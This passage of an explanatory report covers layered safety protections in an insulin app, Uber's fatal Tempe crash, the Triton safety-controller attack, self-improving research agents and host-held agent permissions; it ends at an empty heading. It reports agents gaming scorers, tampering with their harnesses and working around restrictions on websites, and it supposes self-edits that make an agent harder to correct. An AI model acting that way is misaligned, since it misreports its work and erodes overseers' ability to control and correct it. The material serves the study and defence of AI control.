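FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for DEKA Loop, a later copy of the same software built into a pump, shows what clearance changed. Patients can set their target range between 87 and 180 mg/dL and the glucose level at which insulin delivery stops between 67 and 110 mg/dL. The open-source code has the same bounds, apart from rounding. Clearance did not require stricter limits, but patients using the cleared product have no source code to edit. The cleared version also accepts only pumps and sensors that the maker has validated.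 It can change the basal rate by itself but needs the user to confirm a correction bolus, so in this respect it is closer to the first OpenAPS algorithm than to current open-source practice.

DEKA ran the copy and the original through about a million random 24-hour simulations to show that they matched. The results agreed in 99.76% of them. In the rest, tiny differences in arithmetic pushed a value across a hard threshold and changed the later results. The tests establish that the two programs behave alike, but the evidence that either is safe still comes from Tidepool's clinical study.

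Even with that evidence, the FDA was still uncertain about how Tidepool Loop would perform in a broader population than the one studied, and planned to order a study of patients after the product went on sale. When the FDA cleared DEKA Loop, Tidepool Loop had not yet reached the market and the study had not begun, so the agency decided to order one for DEKA Loop too. According to Tidepool, Sequel Med Tech now sells the software as twiist Loop.

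## A test car and a petrochemical plant: protective layers switched off or reprogrammed

Someone who edits the dose cap in an insulin app intends to change a limit, but a machine can also lose protection when engineers switch off one layer to make room for a new system, as Uber did in its self-driving test cars. At a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers through the connection that technicians use to maintain them.

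### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the official account. Uber's system served as an advanced controller. It relied partly on machine learning and was still in development, so errors were to be expected.

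The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, a protective layer that warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. It could respond to pedestrians when travelling at up to 43 mph, and could slow the car by up to 28 mph. City Safety was active whenever a person drove. It switched off automatically when the operator engaged Uber's system, whereas fighter pilots can choose whether to switch off their ground-collision system.

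Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system could misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems tried to brake.

These are real objections to running separate layers side by side, because a car that brakes for no reason is dangerous too. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The figures do not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

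Worry about false alarms also led Uber to restrict its own system's braking. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reported in May 2018 that Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour. According to the final report, the software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

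### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | City Safety, in Volvo's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classed her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision | |
| 2.5 | Predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane | Would have warned the driver |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object | |
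| 1.4 | | Would have started braking |
| 1.2 | Recognised the danger and began its one-second wait | |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | |

Each time Uber's system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

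Even so, Uber's software detected the danger only 0.2 s after City Safety would have started to brake. The two systems differed more in how they responded. When Uber's software detected the danger, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 m from the point of impact. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had worked at full strength immediately. At Uber's limit of 0.71 g, it needed about 27 m. The software therefore treated the collision as unavoidable and did not brake hard.

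Without the one-second wait, the car would still have hit the pedestrian, at about 35 mph instead of 39 by a rough calculation. Braking was limited to building up at 5 m/s³, so it would have taken 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time remaining. After the crash, Uber raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have brought the impact speed below 25 mph.

Volvo simulated City Safety's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at 43 mph, the top of City Safety's speed range for pedestrians, and a 28 mph reduction would leave it at 15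 mph, which is faster than the simulated impact speeds.

The NTSB concluded that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. A physical test supports this conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### The remaining layer was a person

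Because City Safety was off and the braking of Uber's own system was restricted, Uber relied on the operator to respond in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked back at the road about one second before impact. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it combined their jobs into one.

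The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that switching off City Safety without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk. How much the loss of one layer matters depends on the others. In this case, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

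Nobody had altered City Safety's thresholds, but complete mediation failed, because nothing compared the car's movement with those thresholds while Uber's system drove.

Uber resumed road tests nine months later with City Safety active. To resolve the conflict between the two layers, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. Uber also removed the one-second wait, allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than 4 s before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

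Uber also put two people in each car again and limited the tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms, but only at that lower speed.

### Safety controllers with a key

Petrochemical plants commonly use one set of controllers to run the process and another, called a *safety instrumented system*, to stop it in an emergency. Like the water heater's separate cut-off, the safety system does not depend on the process controllers to detect danger. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes how malware called Triton disrupted such a system in Saudi Arabia in August 2017.

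E&E News' *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019) identifies the site as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline, although the control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. The shutdown happened because an attacker had tampered with the safety controllers from an engineering workstation. Giles (2019), in MIT Technology Review, reports that Julian Gutmanis, a security consultant the plant called in that summer, found software that let the hackers take over the safety system.

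The controllers were Triconex devices made by Schneider Electric. Technicians occasionally have to change a controller's program, for example when the plant gets new equipment. A physical key switch on the front determines when the controller accepts changes.

*Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a 2012 document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains the switch on a version of the controller intended for nuclear plants. In the RUN position, the switch stops the controller from accepting messages that would write to it. Three processors monitor the switch and vote on its position, so one faulty reading should not unlock the controller. In the PROGRAM position, a computer that is not safety equipment can load a new program.

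The key switch is a simple form of integration-level enforcement. An attacker on the network cannot turn the key, so reprogramming the controller requires someone to be standing next to it. At the Saudi plant, however, the security firm Dragos found that the key was in the program position at the time of the attack, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The safety system was also connected to the plant's operations network, contrary to recommended practice. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, six controllers were left in the program position. Its host guesses that staff did this to avoid the ten-minute walk from the control room.

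Two edits in the NRC document, which do not concern the Saudi plant, show that the protection depends partly on how each site sets up and uses the controllers. A draft said that plants would prevent the programming computer from being connected while the controller was in service. The manufacturer asked to change "prevented" to "controlled through plant-specific procedures". The draft also said that an alarm sounds in the control room when the key is not in RUN. The manufacturer changed this to say that a plant can program the controller to provide such an alarm. The NRC's staff accepted both changes as clarifications.

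### A safe shutdown, but not a contained attack

Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* describes the result as a safe shutdown. The controllers stopped the process when something went wrong, so the incident interrupted production but did not cause an explosion. The shutdown is weak evidence that the design could contain an attack, because an attacker could instead reprogram a safety system to ignore a dangerous condition. The plant would then run normally until it needed the protection. Chemical Processing adds that someone could repeat the attack on other makes of controller.

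Schneider advised keeping the key out of the program position except during programming, removing it and storing it securely, and isolating the safety network and its programming computers from the rest of the plant. In Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*, a Schneider representative said that Triton would not work on newer versions, but thousands of older devices were still in use. The company was developing a fix for these.

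The attack involved no adaptive component. But while the key is in the program position, any program that can use the engineering workstation has the same access the attackers had. That would include an AI agent that maintains the plant's software. Such an agent could load a faulty revision by mistake, and the safety controllers would run it.

### Rules that separate protection from control

In the United States, the rule for nuclear reactors is Criterion 24 of the general design criteria, "Separation of Protection and Control Systems". CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, still listed it in August 2026. If any one control component fails, or any one protection component that both systems use fails or is removed, the remaining protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. Designers must also limit connections between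 the two systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

Suppose a reactor's control and protection systems share a temperature sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system may raise the power while the protection system receives the same false reading. Criterion 24 permits this sharing only if the designers show that the protection system still works, with its full redundancy, without that sensor.

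IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, similarly requires companies to keep their ordinary control system separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety functions, unless they build that system to the standard's safety requirements. The 2016 edition also requires companies to assess security risks to the safety system. This assessment matters for attacks like Triton, because a separate safety controller can survive any failure of the control system and still accept a harmful program from a maintenance computer.

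Separation rules vary between facilities. According to NRC guidance, most research reactors and other small non-power facilities can pose an acceptably small risk without separating the reactor protection system from other systems. For larger plants, the applicable edition of the detailed engineering standard depends partly on when the plant was licensed, according to another NRC document.

Regulators also face the conflict that arose in the Volvo, where two systems could send different commands to the same actuator. The NRC's staff have published positions on communication and command priority, and Invensys, the controller's manufacturer, responded to them in *Tricon Applications in Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems* (2012). The basic principle is that a safety command that moves equipment to its safe state overrides every other command. This works well for a reactor, because shutting down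 is nearly always the safe choice. It is harder to apply to a car, where sudden braking can cause a collision, so Uber and Volvo let the priority depend on the circumstances.

Uber had no comparable obligation to keep City Safety on. According to the company, all systems required by federal vehicle standards stayed active while its software drove the car, and City Safety was not a required system.

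### AI in plants

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published guidance on AI in industrial plants and other critical infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

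The guidance also recommends sending data out of the plant network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. An AI program that only receives data cannot change a safety controller. The protection is weaker where AI updates the control logic itself. In those cases, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, and points where a person can intervene.

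The agencies say that as operators gain experience, they can move from fixed software safety thresholds to anomaly detection. This could catch faults that a fixed threshold would miss. But if a learned detector replaced the fixed threshold, a learning error could change what the system treats as dangerous. Keeping the fixed threshold in a separate safety system would avoid this.

All this advice is voluntary. The agencies also warn that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for a plant to fail, and that false alarms can distract operators or stop the process unnecessarily.

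A joint report by the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators, covered in FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use*, reaches similar conclusions. It notes that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and therefore suggests using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, as well as using diverse, redundant and isolated systems.

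The AI's reliability still matters even when the protection is separate. If failures of the protection system are independent of the events that require it to act, then roughly:

accident rate = how often the protection must act × chance that it fails to act.

Suppose a plant's shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If a conventional controller lets the process reach the limit once in ten years, the expected rate is one accident in 10,000 years. If an AI controller does so once a month, the rate rises to about one in 83 years, with the same shutdown system and limit.

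The NRC has so far relied largely on its existing rules. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an agency official said the regulations were flexible enough to cover AI, but that it was harder to show an AI system was explainable enough to meet them. A study of the agency's guides, reported by Nuclear Engineering International, found that those on safety-related software were adequate for AI but might need supplements.

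Regulators are also practising on examples. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise in which participants prepared a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. The NRC held a public workshop in September 2026 that covered regulatory and technical questions about AI in the nuclear sector. The agency's AI page, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the US government's new name for AI, lists this workshop and a strategic plan but no AI-specific rule.

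Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting large parts of its reactor regulations, including Part 50, which contains the general design criteria. Its chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

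## Self-rewriting research agents: fixed scoring around changeable code

A plant can run its safety controllers and its AI software on different machines. An AI agent that improves itself by editing its own code may lack this separation, because the program that solves problems and the program that scores the solutions can be text files in the same folder. The agent can raise its score by writing a better solver or by changing the scorer, and both are ordinary file edits. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used an AI auditor to examine published runs of five agent systems. The auditor flagged edits that compromised safeguards, such as scoring or record-keeping, in all five.

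### What the Infinity Machine may rewrite

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that keeps the two kinds of file apart. The agent works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a given task. A language model spends up to an hour on each attempt, writing and running its own search code. A second model, the *meta agent*, studies past runs and proposes changes to the system itself.

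The system may change the files in the *genome*, which consists of both agents' instructions, the meta agent's own procedure, tools, and a playbook of lessons from earlier runs. The *kernel* holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the spending limits, the archive of earlier versions, and the gate that controls whether an edit takes effect. Under Ganesan's rule, anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

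A proposed edit has to pass these checks:

1. It changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the original, byte for byte.
2. The edited system does about as well as the current one on two sets of test tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and neither may fall by more than 0.03.
3. The edited system costs at most 1.5 times as much to run.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it.

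In plain English text, a byte is one character. If an edit changed the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.08, one byte would differ, and the kernel would reject the edit before running any tests. This check only compares bytes, so disguising an edit's purpose wouldn't help it pass. The kernel also rejects harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling in a comment.

Agents work in sandboxes, isolated environments that do not contain the kernel's code, its scorers or the hidden data. When an attempt ends, the kernel runs the scorer on the solution in a separate sandbox and ignores any score the agent reported. This is integration-level enforcement, and it would protect the scorer during an attempt even if the byte comparison had a bug.

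Large gains trigger a review because a sudden jump may come from an edit that exploits a flaw in the tests rather than one that improves the method. But the gate compares each edit only with the current version, so its limits do not bound the total change over a series of edits. Three edits that each raise the score by 0.15 would raise it by 0.45 without triggering a review, and three that each raise the cost by half would make the system about 3.4 times as expensive.

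### Results from an unedited system

Ganesan spent about $180 on model usage over six days and fourteen problems. The system produced four results that beat the published records on open problems in quantum information. One was a circuit that prepares a state of the Golay code, which protects quantum data from errors. The circuit needs 6 layers of gates, while the best published circuit with the same number of gates needs 8. In a later project, the system cut the simulated energy use of a chip design by 78%.

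All of these results came from the original genome. The only self-written edit to reach the gate was a set of four playbook notes, one of which advised against repeating searches that earlier runs had tried. The notes raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but the gate rejected them because they made the system 2.02 times as expensive to run. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

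The trial therefore tested little besides the cost limit. The scores were already 0.927 and 1.000, so no edit could have raised either one by 0.3, and playbook notes do not modify kernel files. Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for them.

### A protected scorer that measured the wrong thing

The agents did find ways to raise their scores without touching the scorer. Ganesan counts four such incidents. One task asked for an error-correcting code on seven qubits, the units of quantum information, with the largest possible dimension *K*. The best known code has *K* = 24. The scorer gave partial credit for near misses, depending on how large an error *r* remained:

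value = (*K* − 1) + 0.999 × (−log₁₀ *r*) / 9.

An agent submitted a candidate with *K* = 25 and *r* = 0.072, which is not a working code. Its score under the formula is 24.13, higher than the 24 for a working code. Ganesan then restricted partial credit to errors below 0.01. Another task was to build the smallest possible AI model that adds two numbers. The agents cut a model from five parameters to one by rewriting the other four as constants, which the scorer did not count.

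According to Ganesan, two of the scoring programs written by the operator stayed exploitable for a full iteration. The boundary held in all of these incidents, since no agent changed the kernel and the kernel ran each scorer as written. But the measure inside the boundary was wrong, much as the protected text of a hospital's alarm rule can stay unchanged while every critical alarm fails. Hidden data did not always help either, because on tasks with an exact check, the hidden score came from running the same scorer again.

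Ganesan also ran the system three times with an agent writing the scorer. The kernel tried the scorer on cases with known answers, a second agent tried to fool it, and a third checked the final result without access to the scorer. In the first run, these checks caught an out-of-date record. In the second, they missed a score that ran backwards. The task concerned sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparators that each swap two values if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort 31 inputs with fewer than 180 comparators:

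| Comparators | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 181 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The second agent wrote 23 files meant to fool the scorer, which rejected them all. The scorer correctly identified which networks sort but ranked them incorrectly. If an agent had found a network with 179 comparators, the system would have treated it as a worse result and left it out of the final report. The cases with known answers already included networks of 186, 181 and 180 comparators, so comparing their scores with one another would have exposed the error. Ganesan recommends adding this check.

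In two of the four gaming incidents, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Reading those reports takes little effort, but it works as a safeguard only while agents are open about what they do. The repairs also required someone who could edit the kernel, or the faulty scorers would have stayed in use. In a search for planets in telescope data, the scoring program was rewritten four times.

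### A proof agent that cannot mark its own work

Mathematical proof avoids part of this problem, because the same checker works for every theorem and a proof either passes or fails. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check step by step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes Lean proofs and can rewrite its own instructions, tools and working method, including the code that proposes further changes (*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*). Only a fixed program, the *trusted runtime*, runs Lean and determines whether the agent has proved a theorem.

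Suppose the agent has to prove a hard theorem but returns a valid proof of 1 + 1 = 2 and reports success. The runtime ignores the report. It combines the agent's proof with the original theorem statement, and Lean rejects the result because the two do not match. The runtime also rejects proofs that contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step, or commands that declare a different theorem. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its files. If the runtime detects a change to its own files, it reverts or rejects the change and records it.

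Over 15 generations, the share solved in a separate set of 244 problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. Progress was uneven, and one agent from the ninth generation solved only 11.9%, fewer than the original. Li and colleagues ran the experiment once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A system with a hand-designed method and a different underlying model has solved 99.2% of the same set.

The agents adapted to what the runtime rewarded. It required a record of intermediate steps with each proof but gave no credit for the quality of that record. Most agents supplied a shallow list and put their effort into repairing whole proofs after error messages. Some also relied on `native_decide`, a Lean command that settles a statement by running compiled code. Accepting such a proof means trusting Lean's compiler as well as its proof checker, which can have flaws of its own.

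The agents' results also influence which problems they face next. Once the best agent solves more than 30% of the current set, the runtime replaces up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. To keep scores comparable, it runs the best agent again on the new set and scales later scores up to offset any drop. An agent that did badly on this second run, by chance or on purpose, would inflate the scores of later agents, but it could not make Lean accept a failed proof.

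### Checking every state of a small model

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system for running AI agents that uses type-level enforcement to protect the tests for changes to its safety policy. A self-improvement program proposes these changes in a small language that has terms for thresholds and blocked categories but none for the tests, so the program cannot express an edit to them. The Infinity Machine's meta agent could write such an edit, but the gate would reject it. Soni's system automatically applies a stricter policy if it passes the tests, while a looser one needs a person's approval. In a demonstration, the system lowered its risk-score threshold for notifying someone from 0.80 to 0.59.

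Each new feature must also pass tests that Soni wrote before the feature. Some of these tests check numbered invariants by *exhaustive enumeration*. For example, if a permission token can be absent, valid or used, an action can be waiting or done, and the agent can be running or paused, the model has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The checker begins with the starting state, lists every state it can reach in one step, and repeats this from each new state until no more appear. If a state breaks an invariant, the path to it is a counterexample.

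Soni's main model has 291 reachable states, and these invariants held in all of them:

| Invariant | Requirement | Steps to failure in the broken model |
|---|---|---|
| INV-1 | No action without a matching, unexpired token | 4 |
| INV-4 | No action in any later time step after a supervisor pauses or stops the agent | 8 |
| INV-5 | Each token works only once | 5 |

The last column comes from models that Soni broke on purpose. A checker that approves everything looks the same as a working one until it runs on a model it should reject. The broken models show that the checker can catch these particular faults.

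Enumeration checks every case in its grid, so within that grid it is stronger than ordinary testing. It does not cover larger systems, where a fault might appear only when more agents or tokens interact than the model contains. It also does not check the learned component that estimates an action's risk. If that component rates a dangerous action as safe, the system issues a valid token and INV-1 still holds.

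The real program may also differ from the model, so Soni checks by replaying records of the program's behaviour through the model. The model accepted a million synthetic records and rejected a handmade one that bypassed the token check. But the million records were all legal by design, so they mainly show that the model does not reject legal behaviour.

A later gate decides whether the system may adopt a change to its own abilities. Soni enumerated all 72 possible inputs to this gate and found that it approves a change only after a verified gain. Whether there was a gain is one of the inputs, so the gate would not detect a backwards score like the one for sorting networks, even though it handles all 72 cases correctly. On real hardware, the gate let a small model improve from 20% to 70% accuracy and rejected a change that only made the model more confident.

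Soni reports that INV-1 to INV-6 held through six further releases, but describes enumeration for only three of them. All the results come from Soni's own tests, which Soni acknowledges is a basic limitation.

### Statistical tests for self-edits

When a gate compares scores on a limited number of tasks, an edit that makes the agent worse can look like an improvement by luck. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed *Gödel machine* rewrites itself only after proving that a change is useful, but such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and gives the system a lifetime error budget, like the one for revisions to the hospital alarm rule.

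Here the budget *δ* limits the chance of ever adopting a candidate that is no better than the current version. One way to divide it across attempts is to allow attempt *k* an error chance of *α*ₖ = *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. With a budget of 5%, the first attempt is allowed 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

Strict tests need a lot of data. One such test accepts a candidate if its average gain over *n* examples exceeds √(2 ln(1/*α*ₖ)/*n*). Confirming a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 18,400 examples on the first attempt and about 38,500 on the tenth. With only 200 examples, even the first attempt would need a gain of more than 19 points.

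Wu and colleagues ran a different test on an image classifier whose learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the model, could change between rounds. Further training at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 made the model 11.9 points more accurate in 25,000 test draws, and the system adopted it. A model trained further at 0.001 scored 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test, so the system kept the earlier model.

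In a simpler numerical task, 76.5% of runs that relied on a quick screening adopted at least one change that did not help. No runs with the lifetime budget did, but they used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change at 5% without a lifetime budget also produced no errors and used fewer evaluations than the budget did, so this task does not show that the budget is worth the extra evaluations.

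*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested two versions of the statistical Gödel machine with 200 validation examples. In 30 runs each, one version accepted no edits and the other accepted three. With a gate that accepted any edit with a higher score, on average 46% of the accepted edits were no improvement. The paper's own method limits the expected share of bad edits among those accepted, instead of the chance of ever accepting one. It reduced that average to 2.8%. Its formal guarantee is much looser and, with the paper's settings, allows up to 30% of accepted edits, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more.

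That may be acceptable for a performance score, since an operator can go back to an earlier version, but it would not be for edits that could remove a safety limit. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the budget records in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. They also point out that an error budget cannot fix a wrong objective. In the sorting-network task, more data would only have given a statistical gate stronger evidence that larger networks were better.

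*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on this gate with established statistical methods, but does not prove that their combination is safe when an agent proposes its own edits. Such an agent may exploit any slack in the tests, and each edit changes the conditions under which the system judges it.

### Can people still correct the agent?

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that fixed limits do not preserve a self-modifying system's ability to learn from later correction, which they call *teachability*. A limit controls what the agent does now. The agent could obey every limit and still become harder to correct by changing which concepts it can represent, how strongly new evidence affects it and which future edits it accepts.

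Suppose an agent learns from task rewards and human corrections, initially weighted at 0.5 each. Corrections slow its progress on the task, so a series of self-edits lowers their weight to 0.05. The agent still passes its tests, but each correction now changes it only a tenth as much. Making the model much larger can have a similar effect, because it might learn 100 corrections as 100 exceptions without changing its general behaviour. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes the related theoretical point that a better validation score is not enough unless the range of models an agent can reach stays bounded relative to the data.

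The image classifier shows the trade-off on a small scale. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth made the model more accurate, and the gate was right to approve it, but the lower rate also means that each later example changes the model less. The researchers can raise the rate again, but a system that controlled such settings itself might have no reason to do so.

Wang and colleagues' experiment, which they present as a toy illustration, gives the argument little support. They trained one simple classifier up to a fixed limit and another well past it. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. An identical set of corrections then improved accuracy on new cases by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second, with a reported spread of more than 0.3 points around each figure. The second classifier also only trained for longer and did not modify itself.

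How much the objection matters depends on how people correct the system. The Infinity Machine's operator can restore an earlier genome or edit the kernel without the agent having to learn anything. A person can reset the thresholds in Soni's policy. The Lean agent does need to respond to error messages, but one that ignored them would probably prove fewer theorems and leave fewer descendants.

The objection is stronger where corrections pass through the part that changes. Ganesan guides the agents with written notes on each task, and the genome contains instructions that shape how they use those notes. An edit that made the agents ignore the notes could pass the gate if scores and costs stayed acceptable. In a system that retrains its own model, restoring an old version would also discard everything useful it had learned since.

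Wang and colleagues accept that hard limits are often the safest immediate defence, but they propose adding a second gate that would reject any edit that made the system less responsive to correction. One way to test this is to give the old and new versions the same small set of corrections and compare how much each version's behaviour changes on new cases. They add that this gate must also be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could loosen or delete it. In the Infinity Machine, the gate would belong in the kernel. It could have the same kind of fault there as the scorers, because an agent might learn to respond only to the corrections in the test.

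## Tool-using AI agents: permissions held by the host and proofs about them

The Infinity Machine's agents solve puzzles inside a sandbox, so the main thing to protect from them is the scoring. Other AI agents need limits on what they do when they edit a company's files, send messages and issue refunds. The easiest way to set a limit is to write it into the agent's instructions, for example "never change anything in the billing folder", but the model reads this as text, like all its other input, and may not follow it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that when its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. The company also reported that it had suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

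Cutting off access works whether or not the model cooperates. Permissions can work the same way if they belong to the *host*, the software that runs the agent and carries out its requests. If the host has no recorded permission to change the billing folder, a request to change it fails, whatever led the agent to make it. The hospital planner's host could rely on a list of six typed requests, but a general-purpose agent may write new tools while it runs, so its designers cannot list every request in advance.

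### An agent that can change its tools but not its permissions

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a prototype that acts as a small operating system for AI agents. An agent on it can load packages of instructions called Skills, write its own tools, start child agents, and save its state as a checkpoint. All of these can change what the agent can request, but none gives it more authority over existing files or services.

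The host records permissions as *capabilities*. Each capability specifies a resource and what its holder may do with it, and can have an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. Suppose an agent may read and write in the folder `docs` but only read in `billing`. The agent writes a tool called `fix_invoices` that edits billing files, and the host adds it to the agent's list of tools. When the agent runs the tool, it has to request the write from the host, which denies it because the agent has no capability for writing in `billing`.

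Before the host carries out a request *r* from an agent *p*, six conditions must hold:

admit(*p*, *r*) = live ∧ capability ∧ ceiling ∧ approval ∧ budget ∧ primitive.

The agent must still be running and have a capability for the action. The action must fall within the ceiling for the current task, if the host has set one, and either a fixed policy or a person must approve it. Enough budget must remain, and the request must go through one of the host's built-in operations, which Zhang calls primitives. All of these conditions must hold, so a person's approval cannot make up for a missing capability.

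Sending data out requires a further check. An agent might have permission both to read a confidential file and to upload code to an outside server. Each action is harmless alone, but together they could leak the file. The host therefore labels data by sensitivity, applies those labels to anything the agent produces from the data, and compares them with what each recipient may receive. For some recipients, a person can approve a one-time release of a specific item.

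### Four invariants

Zhang builds the system around four invariants:

1. *No implicit authority over existing resources.* New tools, Skills, child agents and restored checkpoints do not add permissions over anything that already exists. An agent can receive permissions over things it creates, and the host can deliberately grant more.
2. *Every condition holds when the host acts.* The host checks again, just before acting, anything that might have changed since the first check.
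3. *A record comes before the action.* The host stores what it is about to do, then links the outcome to that record.
4. *Restarting does not repeat an action.* After a crash, the host does not resend a request whose outcome it cannot establish.

The last two protect limits on totals. Suppose an agent may issue one $50 refund, and the host crashes after sending the request but before the bank replies. After restarting, the host marks the outcome as unknown and treats the permission as used, because if it sent the request again, the customer might receive $100. It can look for a receipt if the bank's service supports this, and otherwise leaves the matter to a person.

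The repeated check in the second invariant shortens the gap between decision and action, but cannot eliminate it when the action happens on someone else's server. Zhang also reports one exception to the usual sequence, in which a read-only inspection of a code repository runs before the host establishes permission for the operation.

### Child agents and restored checkpoints

A parent agent can pass on some or all of its permissions to a child but cannot add any:

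permissions of child ⊆ permissions of parent.

The agent in the example could give a child read access to `docs`. The child could not then give a grandchild write access, even though the original agent has it.

Budgets need a different rule, because several children could each stay within their own limit but together exceed the parent's. Agent libOS counts everything a child uses against the limits of the child and all its ancestors. If a parent may make 100 tool calls and gives two children a limit of 60 each, and the first child uses all 60, the second can make only 40.

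Checkpoints could also undo a limit. Suppose an agent saves its state at 10:00, while it has write access to `docs` and `billing`. At 10:30 the operator withdraws access to `billing`, and at 11:00 the agent starts a copy of itself from the checkpoint. If the host restored everything in the saved state, the agent would regain the access it had lost. The host instead keeps only permissions that are both in the checkpoint and still valid:

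{docs, billing} ∩ {docs} = {docs}.

It also drops permissions with a limited number of uses, because an agent could otherwise multiply those uses by copying itself. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo outside effects, such as an email the agent sent at 10:45.

### Tests with scripts and with a real model

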